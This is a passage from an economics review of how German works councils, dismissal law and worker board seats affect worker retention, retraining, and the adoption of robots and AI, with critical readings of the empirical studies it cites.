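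The 8,823 workers at adopting plants came from at most about 215 plants, so each plant had around 40 or more on average. By a rough calculation, if plant-wide events explained just 5% of the variation in who leaves, the correct standard errors would be about 1.7 times those that ignore such events. The best estimate would still be 4 points, but the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger than the paper's charts suggest. The splits by age and labour market rest on even fewer plants.

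The robot questions also appeared only in the 2019 survey, so a plant that bought robots in 2015 and closed in 2017 isn't in the sample. The study would therefore miss any plant that closed before 2019 because its council had protected jobs.

Stronger evidence that councils can cause retention comes from a study that wasn't about robots. Thomas Dohmen and his co-authors, whose work the University of Bonn (2025) summarises, looked at German companies where the share of blue-collar workers on the council rose after an election or after a retiring member was replaced. Job security improved and wages stayed stable. All the companies compared had councils, so differences between companies that elect councils and those that don't can't explain the result. Retirements are also fairly accidental, which makes it harder to argue that a company's prospects changed both the council and the layoffs. The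 study supports the view that councils caused at least part of the 4 points.

### Did the workers get retrained?

Findeisen and colleagues use a simpler method to study training. They compare plants with and without works councils among those that adopted robots for the first time, controlling for industry, size, plant age and the share of highly skilled staff. They say this comparison is descriptive and doesn't identify causes. In the table, "before" covers four to two years before adoption, "during" covers the year before and the year of adoption, and "after" covers the next two years.

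| Plants with a council, compared with those without | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers trained (points) | +4.9 (5.9) | +14.5 (5.4) | +7.0 (5.5) |
| Same, workers in simple jobs | +12.2 (7.6) | +15.2 (6.4) | +2.0 (6.4) |
| Same, workers in skilled jobs | +8.1 (6.4) | +13.5 (6.1) | +9.5 (6.3) |
| Value added per worker (log points, roughly %) | +11 (16) | +15 (10) | +26 (9) |
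| New hires in the first half of the year | −3.4 (2.3) | −7.2 (2.5) | −3.7 (3.1) |
| Total employment (log points, roughly %) | +1.0 (5.3) | −1.6 (5.3) | −5.6 (5.1) |

*German plants adopting robots for the first time. Standard errors in brackets; a gap about twice its standard error is statistically significant at the usual level. Source: Findeisen and colleagues.*

In the first row, the training gap between plants with and without councils triples when the robots arrive and then falls back to about its earlier level, which looks like a burst of retraining. Earlier German studies had already found that plants with councils train more in general, so the new finding is the timing.

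But only the middle figure differs clearly from zero, and that doesn't show that it differs from the 4.9 before it. The increase of 9.6 points would have a standard error of about 8 if the two estimates were independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because many of the same plants appear in both periods, but the paper doesn't test the increase.

The breakdown by type of job weakens the case further. Retraining would matter most for workers in simple jobs, which require no vocational qualification. At council plants, their lead in training was already 12 points before the plants adopted robots. It rose to only 15, then fell sharply to 2.

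The average share of workers trained hardly changed among robot adopters overall, at 29% before adoption, 30% during it and 27% after. If the gap between plants with and without councils still widened by almost 10 points, part of the widening probably came from plants without councils training fewer people while they were busy installing machines. It would be useful for a council to protect the training budget during a disruptive year, but that is different from persuading the firm to launch a retraining programme.

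The survey also doesn't show who took the courses or what they learned. A half-day course on robot safety counts as training, and so does a year spent retraining a welder as a maintenance technician. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that the extra training helped firms keep their workers, and that workers with secure jobs were more willing to learn skills that only their own firm could use, as Freeman and Lazear's theory implies. Both are plausible, but to test the first, researchers would need individual workers' training records to see whether those who took courses were the ones who stayed.

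The hiring figures are better evidence that firms filled jobs from within. During adoption, plants with councils made about seven fewer hires in half a year than similar plants without them, compared with an average of 14 for all adopters. Total employment didn't clearly differ, and neither did the share of plants with vacancies they couldn't fill, so the council plants seem to have staffed the automated plant with existing workers. That leaves fewer openings for job seekers. *Unions and Automation Risk* finds a similar pattern for unions, whose presence cancels the extra hiring of junior and unskilled production workers that automation can bring.

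### Better robots?

Findeisen and colleagues argue that councils make firms drop so-so automation. If so, firms with councils should adopt robots less often, buy better ones when they do, and see larger productivity gains.

The paper reports no statistically significant difference in robot adoption between plants with and without works councils. About 1.6% of the plants in the comparison adopted robots, and those with councils were 0.4 percentage points less likely to do so, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about three-quarters in the adoption rate to an increase of about a quarter. This estimate is too imprecise to show that councils don't hinder robot adoption, or to count against the theory, which implies that some projects don't go ahead.

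Among 187 plants, those with works councils had no more robots per worker than those without, but the share of their robots behind a safety fence was about 17 percentage points higher. This suggests their robots were of higher quality, because fenced robots tend to be large, fast and productive. The plants with councils may also have had fewer robots costing under €50,000, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

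A fence is an odd measure of quality, however, because councils share decisions on workplace safety, and a cautious council might want more fences. The cheaper, unfenced machines are often collaborative robots, designed to work next to a person, and one might expect a council that wants to keep people in their jobs to prefer those. This measure also can't show whether worker representation changes the design of the jobs around a machine.

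Productivity shows the same pattern as training. Council plants' advantage in value added per worker grew from about 11 log points before adoption to 26 (roughly 30%) afterwards. Only the second figure is clearly different from zero, but the 15-point increase is about as large as the standard error of the first estimate alone. Average value added per worker among all adopters was also slightly lower after adoption than before, so the gap may have widened more because productivity fell at plants without councils than because it rose at plants with them.

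In the press release *Technologisation*, from ZEW, the Mannheim institute that published the paper, co-author Oliver Schlenker credits councils with ensuring that firms install suitable robots and train the workforce adequately. That goes further than the paper, which supports only the claim that plants with councils had more fenced robots, trained more people during adoption and were more productive afterwards. *Why Is there Resistance to Works Councils In Germany?* reviews the wider research and finds generally positive links between councils and productivity and, with some limitations, profits, but large differences among employers. Some groups of employers gain little, which may help explain why employers' associations remain wary of councils even when the average result is positive.

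### Do councils slow down technology?

The retention figures cover only firms that automated, so if works councils kept workers mainly by preventing automation, the figures would miss most of their effect. Three other studies provide evidence on this.

Belloc, Burdin and Landini used a survey of managers at more than 20,000 establishments in 28 European countries. Workplaces with elected employee representation were more likely than similar workplaces without it to use robots, and also to use data analytics software. This suggests that worker representatives do not routinely block automation.

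Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that German establishments with works councils had less digital equipment overall. But where many employees did physically demanding work, establishments with councils had more. Councils seem to consider how a technology would affect the workers they represent, and a machine that lifts heavy parts is easier to accept than software that tracks how long each task takes.

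*Digitale und ökologische Transformation, betriebliche Konfliktfelder und die Rolle von Betriebsräten* (Stettes 2024) used a 2022 survey of German companies and found no significant difference in the digital technologies that companies with and without works councils had introduced. Employers fund the German Economic Institute, where Stettes works, but the result doesn't support their usual complaint that councils obstruct new technology.

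The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Genz and colleagues look at how much digital equipment a workplace has, Stettes at what companies have introduced, and Belloc and colleagues at whether a workplace uses a given technology at all. If a council delayed a purchase by two years without preventing it, the workplace would have less equipment when surveyed, but the delay would hardly affect answers about whether the firm uses robots.

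A works council's legal powers also depend on the type of technology. A German employer can install a robot after informing and consulting the council, but it needs the council's agreement for any device capable of monitoring employees, which includes much digital equipment. If this explains the difference between the robot results and those of Genz and colleagues, councils should slow the adoption of software more than that of machines, though none of the three studies tests this directly.

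The European survey also covers forms of worker representation with very different powers. In some countries the workplace representative is a union delegate, and in others it is a council that can only ask for information. The average effect across the 28 countries is positive, but the effect could still be negative in the one country where councils can delay a software purchase.

A problem with all three comparisons is that big, well-organised workplaces are more likely to have both representation and advanced technology. Researchers adjust for size, industry and workforce skills, but if the adjustment is incomplete, representation will look better for technology than it is. Managers who expect trouble from a council may also automate before employees elect one, or invest at another site, which would make councils look worse for technology than they are.

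Disputes over new technology may be a better indicator of a council's influence than the number of machines. In Stettes's survey, firms that introduced new processes reported disputes over reorganising work and over which pay grade employees belonged in. Stettes found that works councils eased these disputes only under certain conditions. Findeisen and colleagues measured wages, not pay grades, but the pay protection they found for routine workers may come from councils contesting moves to lower grades. If so, an effective council may well have more disputes with management.

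## Does employment protection make firms retrain workers, or change how they automate?

Strict dismissal law probably doesn't make firms train more people overall. In the strongest study, Italian firms trained more staff after the government made permanent employees easier to dismiss, mainly because the firms then relied less on temporary workers. The evidence on technology is more divided. Firms in countries with strict rules use less AI, but some studies find that strict rules discourage the use of robots and others find that they encourage it. Most of the research on technology compares whole countries, which differ in many ways besides their dismissal law.

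### Training at Italy's 15-employee limit

Until July 2012, Italian workers who won an unfair dismissal case against a firm with more than 15 employees could demand their job back, with pay for the time since the dismissal, or take 15 months' salary instead. In smaller firms, the employer chose between rehiring the worker without back pay and paying compensation of 2.5 to 14 months' salary.

Slow courts made the rule for larger firms very expensive. Labour cases took about 850 days on average between 2007 and 2010, and back pay built up while they ran. *Employment protection and firm-provided training in dual labour markets* (Bratti, Conti and Sulis, 2021) cites estimates of the expected cost of dismissing a blue-collar worker with eight years' service, allowing for settlements and for cases the firm wins. The cost was about 15 months' wages in Trento, where the courts were fast, and 65 months'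 in Salerno, where they were slow. On the German insurer's €45,000 salary, even 15 months comes to about €56,000, more than twice the dismissal cost at which retraining the claims clerk began to pay. If dismissal cost were all that mattered, Italian firms above the limit should have been keen to retrain workers.

The 2012 reform, known as the Fornero Law, changed the rules only for firms above the size limit. It allowed reinstatement only in certain cases, cut compensation and made lawsuits more predictable. Bratti and colleagues used a national survey to see how many workers each firm had trained in 2009 and in 2014. The right to a works council and access to a state scheme for restructuring companies start at the same size, but both rules applied before and after the reform. To separate the reform's effect from theirs, the researchers measured how much the training gap between firms just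 above and just below the limit changed.

Firms just above the limit trained about 1.5 more workers than they otherwise would have, an increase of roughly 50% on the three or so that firms of that size had trained before. Among firms that answered both surveys, the increase was closer to one worker.

The direction of this causal estimate is fairly convincing, but its size is not. When Bratti and colleagues pretended that the limit was 10 employees, they still found an increase of 0.8 workers, which is too large to put down to chance. This may be partly because firms of all sizes trained more people in 2014 than in 2009. If every firm starts training an extra tenth of its staff, a firm of 20 adds two people and a firm of 10 adds one, and the main estimate would include some of that difference in the effect of the reform. Letting the relationship between size and training change over time gives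 a similar figure, 1.4, but its margin of error runs from about zero to three. Comparing only firms with 11 to 20 employees, where this problem is smaller, gives 1.6.

*Employment Protection, Temporary Contracts and Firm-Provided Training* (2018), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, reported that before the reform, firms just above the limit trained 16% to 20% fewer workers. In the 2021 paper's preferred comparison, that gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

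### Why protecting permanent jobs can reduce training

In the cost comparison, the insurer's clerk had a permanent contract. But a firm can avoid dismissal costs by using temporary contracts, and it has little reason to train people who will leave before it recovers the cost of training them. Strict protection could therefore make each permanent employee more likely to get training but reduce the total amount of training, because firms would employ fewer permanent workers.

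The Italian results fit this explanation. After the reform, firms just above the limit employed about 1.7 more permanent workers than they otherwise would have, and staff turnover fell. If firms trained each of these additional workers, that would account for the whole rise in training. Bratti and colleagues also cite a Portuguese reform that tightened protection for regular workers in firms with 11 to 20 employees. After that reform, those firms relied more on fixed-term contracts.

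Temporary workers may also get less training when the gap in protection widens. In a model by Dolado and co-authors, a firm that finds permanent staff expensive to dismiss offers fewer of its temporary workers a permanent job. Those workers make less effort because their chances are poor, and the firm spends less on training them. The Italian evidence supports the shift between types of contract, but it doesn't show whether effort and training also fell in this way.

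It is unclear how these findings apply to the displaced clerk. The Italian gain seems to have come mostly from giving permanent jobs to people who would otherwise have had temporary ones. The study doesn't show that existing permanent employees became more likely to be trained once they were easier to dismiss, and it doesn't separate out workers whose tasks had been automated. The firms were also small, and an employer with 16 staff has few other jobs to retrain anyone for.

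A French tax on dismissing older workers is closer to her case. Messe and Rouland, whose study Bratti and colleagues review, found that the tax had no effect on training for the workers it covered but raised training for those just short of the qualifying age. Firms may have trained people who would soon be expensive to dismiss while there was still time to recover the cost. That would support the idea that dismissal costs encourage retraining, but only for workers with enough years left at the firm, so a displaced clerk of 60 would be protected by the tax but no more likely to be retrained.

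Other studies find little effect either way. Picchio and van Ours found that Dutch manufacturers trained slightly less when they had more flexibility over staffing. Bolli and Kemper found no significant jump in training at firm-size thresholds set by law in Italy or Finland, though in Italy they couldn't separate dismissal law from other rules that start at the same size. Two cross-country comparisons link stricter protection to more training, but the link is very weak in the one covering developing countries, and in the other, firms under stricter rules also used more temporary contracts.

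TUAC agrees that heavy use of temporary contracts harms training, but wants governments to restrict those contracts and leave permanent ones unchanged. It cites Spain, which sharply limited temporary contracts in 2021, and an OECD assessment that their earlier overuse had damaged skills and productivity. The Italian study doesn't test this approach, because Italy narrowed the gap in protection between permanent and temporary workers only by weakening permanent contracts. Restricting temporary contracts instead might bring the same gain in training and keep the dismissal cost that gives firms a reason to retrain incumbent workers. It might also lead firms to hire fewer people.

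### Robots under strict dismissal law

In theory, dismissal costs could lead a firm to use either more robots, since it can switch them off in a slump, or fewer. Researchers using the same international data on robots have found evidence for both.

Presidente tested his model, in which strict dismissal rules encourage automation, on data from 14 rich countries and 18 industries between 1993 and 2013. Strict rules were strongly associated with more robots in industries where output swings unpredictably. He ranked industries by volatility using American figures, because dismissal law in the United States is too weak to have caused much of the volatility there. After Finland tightened its law in 2001, with changes that included giving dismissed workers priority for rehiring, robots per worker rose more in its volatile industries than in those of Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which had not changed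 their laws.

This method rules out causes that affect all of a country's industries equally, such as a recession or general enthusiasm for technology. The results can be read as causal, with some caution, but they concern the difference between volatile and stable industries. Presidente found no significant overall effect of dismissal law on robot use, so strict rules may change where a country uses robots without changing how many it has. He predicts that a reform like Finland's would almost triple the number of robots per worker in the car industry, but his calculation leaves out the uncertain overall effect.

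Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, found that industries added fewer robots per worker in countries with stricter dismissal law. They compared 18 European countries and the United States, using nine aspects of each country's law in 2006 to predict how many robots per worker its industries added over the next ten years. The link was weaker in capital-intensive industries and disappeared in the most capital-intensive ones. They attribute this to hold-up, which gives a firm with expensive equipment more reason to replace its workers.

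They also found that limits on an employer's right to dismiss someone were associated with slower robot adoption, while rules about dismissal procedure were not. This makes sense if firms care about whether they can eventually reduce their workforce and regard the paperwork as a minor expense. In Italy, though, a right to reinstatement cost employers several years' pay largely because the procedure was slow.

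The study's result is a correlation across countries. Their dismissal laws hardly changed during the decade, so the estimate depends on how else, say, France and Britain differ. Traverso and colleagues adjust for income, education, age structure, the size of manufacturing and the type of legal system, but their main model doesn't adjust for how many robots an industry already had in 2006. An industry that had automated early might add fewer robots later regardless of dismissal law.

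A third study, by Koman and co-authors, followed firms in OECD countries as employment protection changed (summarised in the University of Marburg's *New Working Paper*, 2026). When protection became stricter, firms employed fewer people and invested more in other assets, especially in labour-intensive industries. Traverso and colleagues, by contrast, found that strict law discouraged robot adoption least in capital-intensive industries. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because "assets" covers far more than robots, but it is hard to explain both simply by saying that firms replace protected workers with machines.

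Workers' other rights may matter too. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) examines constitutional labour rights, employee representation and union coverage, but not dismissal law, in 35 OECD countries. In industries whose equipment is unusually hard to resell, stronger rights were associated with about 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots a year per thousand workers. The share of workers who belonged to a union made no clear difference. The same institutions were associated with less investment in capital as a whole, most of which needs people to operate it. Presidente doesn't claim that these relationships are necessarily causal, but they suggest that "protection" covers at least two things that could affect automation differently: the cost of dismissing workers and workers' bargaining power while they are employed.

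### Temporary contracts and the kind of innovation

Robot counts don't measure what firms do when they aren't buying robots. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, used a European survey of whether firms had recently introduced a new or improved product (product innovation) or changed how they make or deliver things (process innovation). Automation counts as process innovation, but so do new delivery methods and other changes that displace nobody. Still, process innovation is often related to labour costs. Among innovative firms that cared a lot about cutting labour costs, 80% had changed a process, compared with 48% of those that didn't care.

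Between 2000 and 2016, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden greatly loosened their rules on temporary work. Manera and Uccioli compared manufacturers there with those in 13 European countries that made no such change. The share of workers on temporary contracts rose by between 30% and 50%. The share of firms that innovated stayed about the same, but the type of innovation changed. Among innovative firms, the share with a new product rose about 10 percentage points from 67%, and the share that had only changed processes fell about 10 points, or more than a third. These changes took at least five years to appear and were largest in firms with 10 to 49 employees.

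Manera and Uccioli explain this with a model of a firm whose demand varies. If the law stops the firm from hiring temporary workers when orders jump, it gains a lot from process innovation, which makes its permanent staff more productive. If it can hire temporary workers freely, a better product becomes more valuable, because the firm can quickly take on people to make it.

The estimates are causal only if the five countries would have followed the same path as the other 13 without the reforms. The two groups looked similar in 2000 and showed no clear difference in trend before the reforms. When Manera and Uccioli assigned reforms to countries and years at random, they rarely got a result as strong as the real one. But five countries is a small sample, and Greece, Italy and Portugal went through many other changes in those years. Reforms to permanent contracts had no significant effect, but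 they were smaller, so this is only weak evidence that rules on permanent contracts don't matter.

Together with the Italian training study, these results suggest that looser rules on temporary work make firms less likely to pursue projects that only change how they produce, but also lead them to hire more temporary workers, whom they train least.

### AI adoption

Canton, an economist at the European Commission, reported in *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (April 2026) that firms in countries with stricter employment protection were less likely to use AI. His data come from a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and beyond. He gives the main figures in a Dutch article, *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026). For each one-unit rise in the OECD's index of protection against collective dismissal, a firm was 9.5 percentage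 points less likely to use AI, a big difference given that only about 13% of Dutch firms use it. The comparison adjusts for productivity, industry, firm size, exports and whether firms could find staff with the right skills.

For cloud computing the difference was 1.9 points and not statistically significant. Canton concludes that dismissal law holds back technologies that force a firm to reorganise its work, and has little effect on those it can adopt without reorganising. But he found a gap of 9.9 points for digital security, slightly larger than for AI. Security software rarely changes anyone's job, so it is hard to see why the cost of dismissing people would stop a firm from using it. Firms in countries with strict dismissal law may be slower to adopt some digital tools for other reasons, although one would then expect a bigger gap for cloud computing as well.

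The differences between countries were largest among big firms. AI use rises with firm size, but less steeply in countries where restructuring costs more. In Canton's model, a firm adopts a technology only if it is productive enough to cover the cost of restructuring its workforce. When that cost grows with firm size, even very productive large firms may not adopt it. Start-ups were 17 percentage points more likely than other firms to use AI, which Canton takes as a sign that dismissal law hinders them less. But the figure is an average over all countries, so it may only mean that start-ups like new technology.

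Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared industries within countries, using Eurostat surveys from 2021 to 2025 that cover 15 EU countries and 24 industries. They found that rigid hiring and firing rules were associated with less AI use in industries with high staff turnover. This is better evidence than Canton's because the comparison removes any fixed difference between countries, such as a generally slow approach to digital tools. It is still a correlation, and they present their explanation, that strict rules make it harder to reorganise the workforce around AI, as an interpretation.

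The effect is also slightly surprising in high-turnover industries, because firms there can shrink by not replacing workers who leave. Dismissal costs might matter more when such a firm has to hire people with different skills and isn't sure how the new system will work out. If so, strict rules may slow AI adoption by making firms cautious about hiring, rather than by saving the jobs of workers it would displace.

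Cette and colleagues also found more AI use in industries that had invested more in computer training and in management and organisation. They acknowledge that job protection could help firms adopt AI by encouraging them to train people. Their model holds computer training constant, so its estimate of the effect of strict rules leaves out any benefit through such training. The Italian results suggest that this benefit may be small, or even negative where firms can easily switch to temporary contracts.

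### The trade union reply

In a May 2026 brief, TUAC rejected the claim that job protection explains why Europe attracts less AI investment than the United States. The OECD had called strict protection a potential key reason for Europe's lag in high technology. TUAC instead blames fragmented capital markets and a shortage of venture capital, and says the United States has denser networks of research institutes and more public funding for new technologies. It also points out that countries with very different levels of job protection often have similarly low AI investment.

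That last fact shows that weak job protection isn't enough to attract investment, but strict protection may still have an effect. TUAC's explanation also applies much better to developing AI than to using it. A lack of venture capital can explain why few European AI companies grow large, but not why a big insurer with plenty of cash doesn't buy a finished product. Canton and Cette and colleagues studied firms that use AI, and TUAC doesn't discuss Canton's results, which had come out a month earlier.

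TUAC makes one argument that applies directly to AI use, which is that high turnover can make it harder to introduce technologies that depend on experience and unwritten knowledge. A claims system, for example, needs people who can tell when its answer is wrong. If secure jobs keep those people at the firm, strict protection could reduce the number of firms that try AI but help those that do to use it better. Surveys that only record whether firms use AI would show any drop in adoption but miss any improvement in how well firms use it.

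Dismissal costs could still hold back the development of new technology, for reasons unrelated to displacement. Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, argue that because most ambitious technology projects fail, the cost of closing them makes many unprofitable in the EU. By their estimates, which Canton uses, restructuring in the Netherlands costs about 2.6 years' salary per affected worker. If a project has a four-in-five chance of failing, that adds an expected cost of about two years' salary for everyone hired to work on it. The true figure for new hires is probably lower, because severance usually rises with length of service. Canton, like Coatanlem and Coste, favours some form of "flexicurity", which combines easier dismissal with generous support for people who lose their jobs. Denmark is the usual model. This may protect workers'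 incomes well, but it gives employers less reason to retrain them inside the firm.

### Can the results be reconciled?

| Study | Rule | What happens where the rule is stricter | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratti and colleagues | Dismissal of permanent staff | Firms train fewer workers | Causal, for Italian firms near 15 employees |
| Presidente, on dismissal law | Dismissal | More robots in volatile industries, no clear overall effect | Partly causal, from reforms in several countries |
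| Traverso and colleagues | Dismissal | Slower growth in robots, except in the most capital-intensive industries | Correlation between countries |
| Presidente, on labour rights | Representation, union coverage, constitutional rights | More robots where equipment is hard to resell | Correlation between countries and industries |
| Manera and Uccioli | Temporary contracts | More firms only change processes, fewer launch products | Causal if trends were otherwise the same, from five reforms |
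| Canton | Collective dismissal | Less AI use, especially in large firms | Correlation between countries |
| Cette and colleagues | Hiring and firing | Less AI use in high-turnover industries | Correlation between industries within countries |

*Manera and Uccioli and Bratti and colleagues studied reforms that loosened the rules. The table reverses their results so that every row describes stricter rules.*

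The type of rule explains some of the disagreement. Limits on temporary contracts make it harder for a firm to cope with a busy year, so it has a reason to get more out of its permanent staff. Limits on dismissal make restructuring the existing workforce expensive, which gives the firm a reason to leave things as they are. A country can have strict versions of both, and an index that averages them would hide two opposite effects.

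The technology probably matters as well. Presidente cites earlier research in which strict protection was associated with more machinery but not more information technology, and industries that depended on information technology were smaller. A robot can take over a fixed set of tasks in one part of a factory. Software that drafts an insurer's letters may save little until the firm has changed the jobs of everyone who handles a claim, which is harder if it can't easily move or dismiss them. This difference would explain why findings are more consistent across the AI studies than across the robot studies. Traverso and colleagues and Presidente reach different conclusions about the same machines, so the type of technology can't explain their disagreement. The more likely reason is that Traverso and colleagues estimated an average effect across countries, while Presidente's clear result concerns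 only the difference between volatile and stable industries.

The findings on firm size are harder to reconcile, because Manera and Uccioli found the largest effects in small firms and Canton found them in large ones. Manera and Uccioli suggest that big firms run many projects at once, so a survey question about whether they launched any new product will barely detect a change in emphasis. By the same reasoning, a question about whether a firm uses AI at all should understate the effect of dismissal law on big firms, yet Canton still finds the widest gaps there. Either the effect on large firms really is big, or large firms in countries with strict dismissal law differ from those elsewhere in ways he hasn't measured.

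None of the studies of AI or robots measures how good the projects that firms didn't pursue would have been. If strict rules mainly stop so-so automation, a country could have fewer firms using AI and lose little productivity, while more workers kept their tasks. If the rules stop firms from trying technologies whose value only becomes clear with use, the loss could be much larger. Canton leans towards the second view and TUAC towards the first, but survey data on whether firms use AI can't show which is right.

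## Do worker seats on company boards change investment and layoffs?

Worker seats on company boards probably don't reduce investment, and in the best study they seem to have raised it. Their effect on layoffs is less certain. Large German firms where workers held half the seats protected skilled staff better when their industry was shrinking, but most other research finds that board seats change little.

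Worker members of the supervisory board vote on matters such as whether to outsource a department and which large investments to make. These votes may determine years in advance whether a clerk is dismissed, although worker members, unlike a works council, have no say over the individual dismissal. Company charters often require the board to approve investments above a set sum. If the insurer's claims software cost more than that, worker members could question the plan before management signed the contract, though the shareholders' side could still outvote them.

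Formal votes may be a poor guide to worker members' influence. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining note in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2019) that German supervisory boards usually decide unanimously, so worker members may win changes before a vote. Most worker members also sit on the works council, which can use what they learn on the board. But they have a legal duty to the company as a whole, and shareholders are unlikely to give way on anything that matters much to them.

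### The reform of 1994

Until August 1994, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Parliament then abolished the rule for new corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. So a 300-person insurer founded as a stock corporation in 1993 would still have worker members today, while one founded in 1995 would have none.

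The cutoff date was a late compromise between the government, which wanted to end the rule for all small stock corporations, and the opposition, which wanted to keep it for all of them. They agreed in May to split corporations by age, and the law took effect within months, so founders had little time to react. Jäger and colleagues found no sign that founders had delayed incorporating to avoid the rule, and older corporations can't escape it by re-incorporating as new ones. The reform also changed boards as intended. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the younger one.

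Jäger and colleagues compared 229 stock corporations founded up to two years before or after the cutoff. To check that age alone didn't explain the differences, they also compared older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a third of the seats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assets per worker (log points) | +44 to +59 | 25 to 27 |
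| Value added per worker (log points) | +2 to +8 | 11 to 12 |
| Employment in Germany (log points) | +5 to +7 | 14 to 15 |
| The firm's pay level, adjusted for who works there (log points) | +0.4 to +1.1 | about 1.5 |
| Share of workers leaving each year (points) | −0.1 to −0.9 | up to 1.6 |

*German stock corporations, older compared with younger. The ranges cover the study's main comparisons, with and without limited liability companies as a second control group. Source: Jäger and colleagues.*

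The finding that capital increased is more believable than the size of the increase, which is very large. Firms with worker members had between 55% and 80% more buildings, equipment, patents and other fixed assets per worker. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) summarises an earlier version of the study, which put the increase in the capital stock at 40% to 50%. The researchers roughly calculated that 50% more capital per worker should raise value added per worker by about 14%. Their estimate was lower, though its margin of error is wide enough to include 14%.

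### Why this counts against hold-up

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied the hold-up argument to codetermination. They predicted that workers would start "eating up" the firm's assets, investors would stay away, and the country's capital stock would fall significantly. Jäger and colleagues' estimates rule out more than a small fall in capital per worker.

They also tested the first step in the argument, that board seats help workers claim a larger share of what the firm produces. In the younger corporations, a firm with 10% higher value added per worker paid about 0.7% more in wages. In the older ones, which had workers on the board, it paid about 0.8% more, a difference well within the margin of error. Worker members therefore don't seem to have increased the "tax" on investment that Grout described.

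This is strong evidence that giving workers a third of the board seats doesn't create a hold-up problem. It is much weaker evidence about institutions that do give workers power over pay, such as unions that can strike.

It isn't clear why investment would rise. Jäger and colleagues suggest that worker members take a longer view than shareholders or executives, or that regular contact makes it easier for the two sides to cooperate. Alternatively, managers who want a bigger company may ally with the worker members and spend money on buildings and equipment that shareholders would have preferred as dividends. Profits didn't clearly differ, but the data don't cover dividends.

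What the firms bought matters more to displaced workers than why they bought it. Fixed assets per worker would rise whether a firm installed machines that replaced people or built a better workshop for the people it had. Employment didn't clearly fall, but the estimates are compatible with anything from a cut of about 20% to an increase of about 40%. Worker board members could therefore have approved machines that displaced their colleagues without this study detecting it.

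The figures on departures are imprecise too. Around 9.5% of workers left the younger corporations each year, and board seats made almost no measurable difference to that rate. But Findeisen and colleagues found a works council effect of 4 percentage points over three years during robot adoption, or about 1.3 points a year, and at least some of Jäger and colleagues' estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. Departures also include people who quit, so a fall in layoffs could be hard to see.

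### When the rest of the industry is cutting jobs

Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018) looked at layoffs more directly, in much larger companies. They used data on the workplaces of the top 100 listed German firms from 1990 to 2008 and compared firms that had to give workers half the board seats with firms that didn't. A summary of the study, *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), reports that in periods when other firms in the same industry laid off more than 5% of their workforce, firms where workers held half the seats had no significant layoffs.

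The protection covered white-collar and skilled blue-collar workers. Unskilled blue-collar workers were as exposed as those in the other firms. Kim and colleagues attribute this to unskilled workers having no representatives of their own on the board. Skilled and white-collar workers earned 3.3% less than their counterparts in the other firms. For the claims clerk earning €45,000, that would be about €1,500 a year.

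Kim and colleagues interpret the lower pay as an insurance premium. Shareholders might offer secure jobs in return for lower wages, but workers have little reason to accept if shareholders can drop the promise in the first bad year. Votes on the board make the promise easier to believe. Ellul, in a *Review of Finance* summary of the study, explains that pay is the important test because if worker members simply blocked layoffs that the firm needed, job security would improve but there would be no reason for pay to be lower. Firms where workers held half the board seats did worse than others during shocks but about the same over the whole business cycle, so shareholders neither gained nor lost on average.

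This explanation is plausible, but the study provides weaker causal evidence than the 1994 reform because a firm's own hiring and firing determine which side of the 2,000-employee limit it is on. Jäger and colleagues point out that firms near the limit can cross it repeatedly. A firm that makes big cuts may drop out of the group in which workers hold half the seats, so the result depends on how carefully researchers classify shrinking firms.

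Workers in the comparison firms also usually held a third of the seats, rather than none. Jäger and colleagues' results make it unlikely that giving workers the first third of seats cuts pay by 3.3%, so the insurance would have to start at a share somewhere between a third and a half. But they cite an earlier study by Jan Svejnar, who found that average wages rose by 6% in coal, iron and steel after those industries introduced equal representation in 1951.

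The protection that board seats give workers in a slump may not extend to automation, because worker members might find it much harder to defend jobs whose tasks have gone for good. Becker's firm-specific skills have the same limit. Unskilled manual workers gained nothing from board seats in this study, whereas works councils seem to have protected the pay of routine manual workers when robots were introduced.

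### Finland, Norway and the wider evidence

In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in company decisions, including on boards. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees before the reform with firms that had 50 to 149. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports small wage gains, larger gains in labour productivity, and no sign of harm to investment or firm survival. The productivity result is somewhat less certain because the reform coincided with a deep recession, which may have affected larger and smaller firms differently.

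Finnish firms and workers negotiate the form of worker representation, and usually choose one that involves sharing information more than power. Jäger and Schoefer suspect that this design can improve productivity and stabilise employment without giving workers much more bargaining power over pay. This fits Freeman and Lazear's argument that representation is valuable partly because the two sides exchange information.

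In Norway, Blandhol, Mogstad, Nilsson and Vestad found that people in firms with worker directors earned more and had steadier incomes. But these firms were also larger and more unionised, and among firms of similar size and union membership, worker directors made little or no difference. Simple comparisons of firms with and without worker directors can therefore mislead, including any that show fewer layoffs.

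In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy reviewed research from several countries and found small effects overall. They also compared countries before and after ten major codetermination reforms between 1960 and 2019, and found no significant change in wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity growth or economic growth. National figures are too noisy to rule out moderate effects. But firms don't seem to keep their workforces just below the size at which codetermination starts, which suggests that managers don't find it very costly. Researchers recently found similar results for large firms in France, where labour relations are more hostile.

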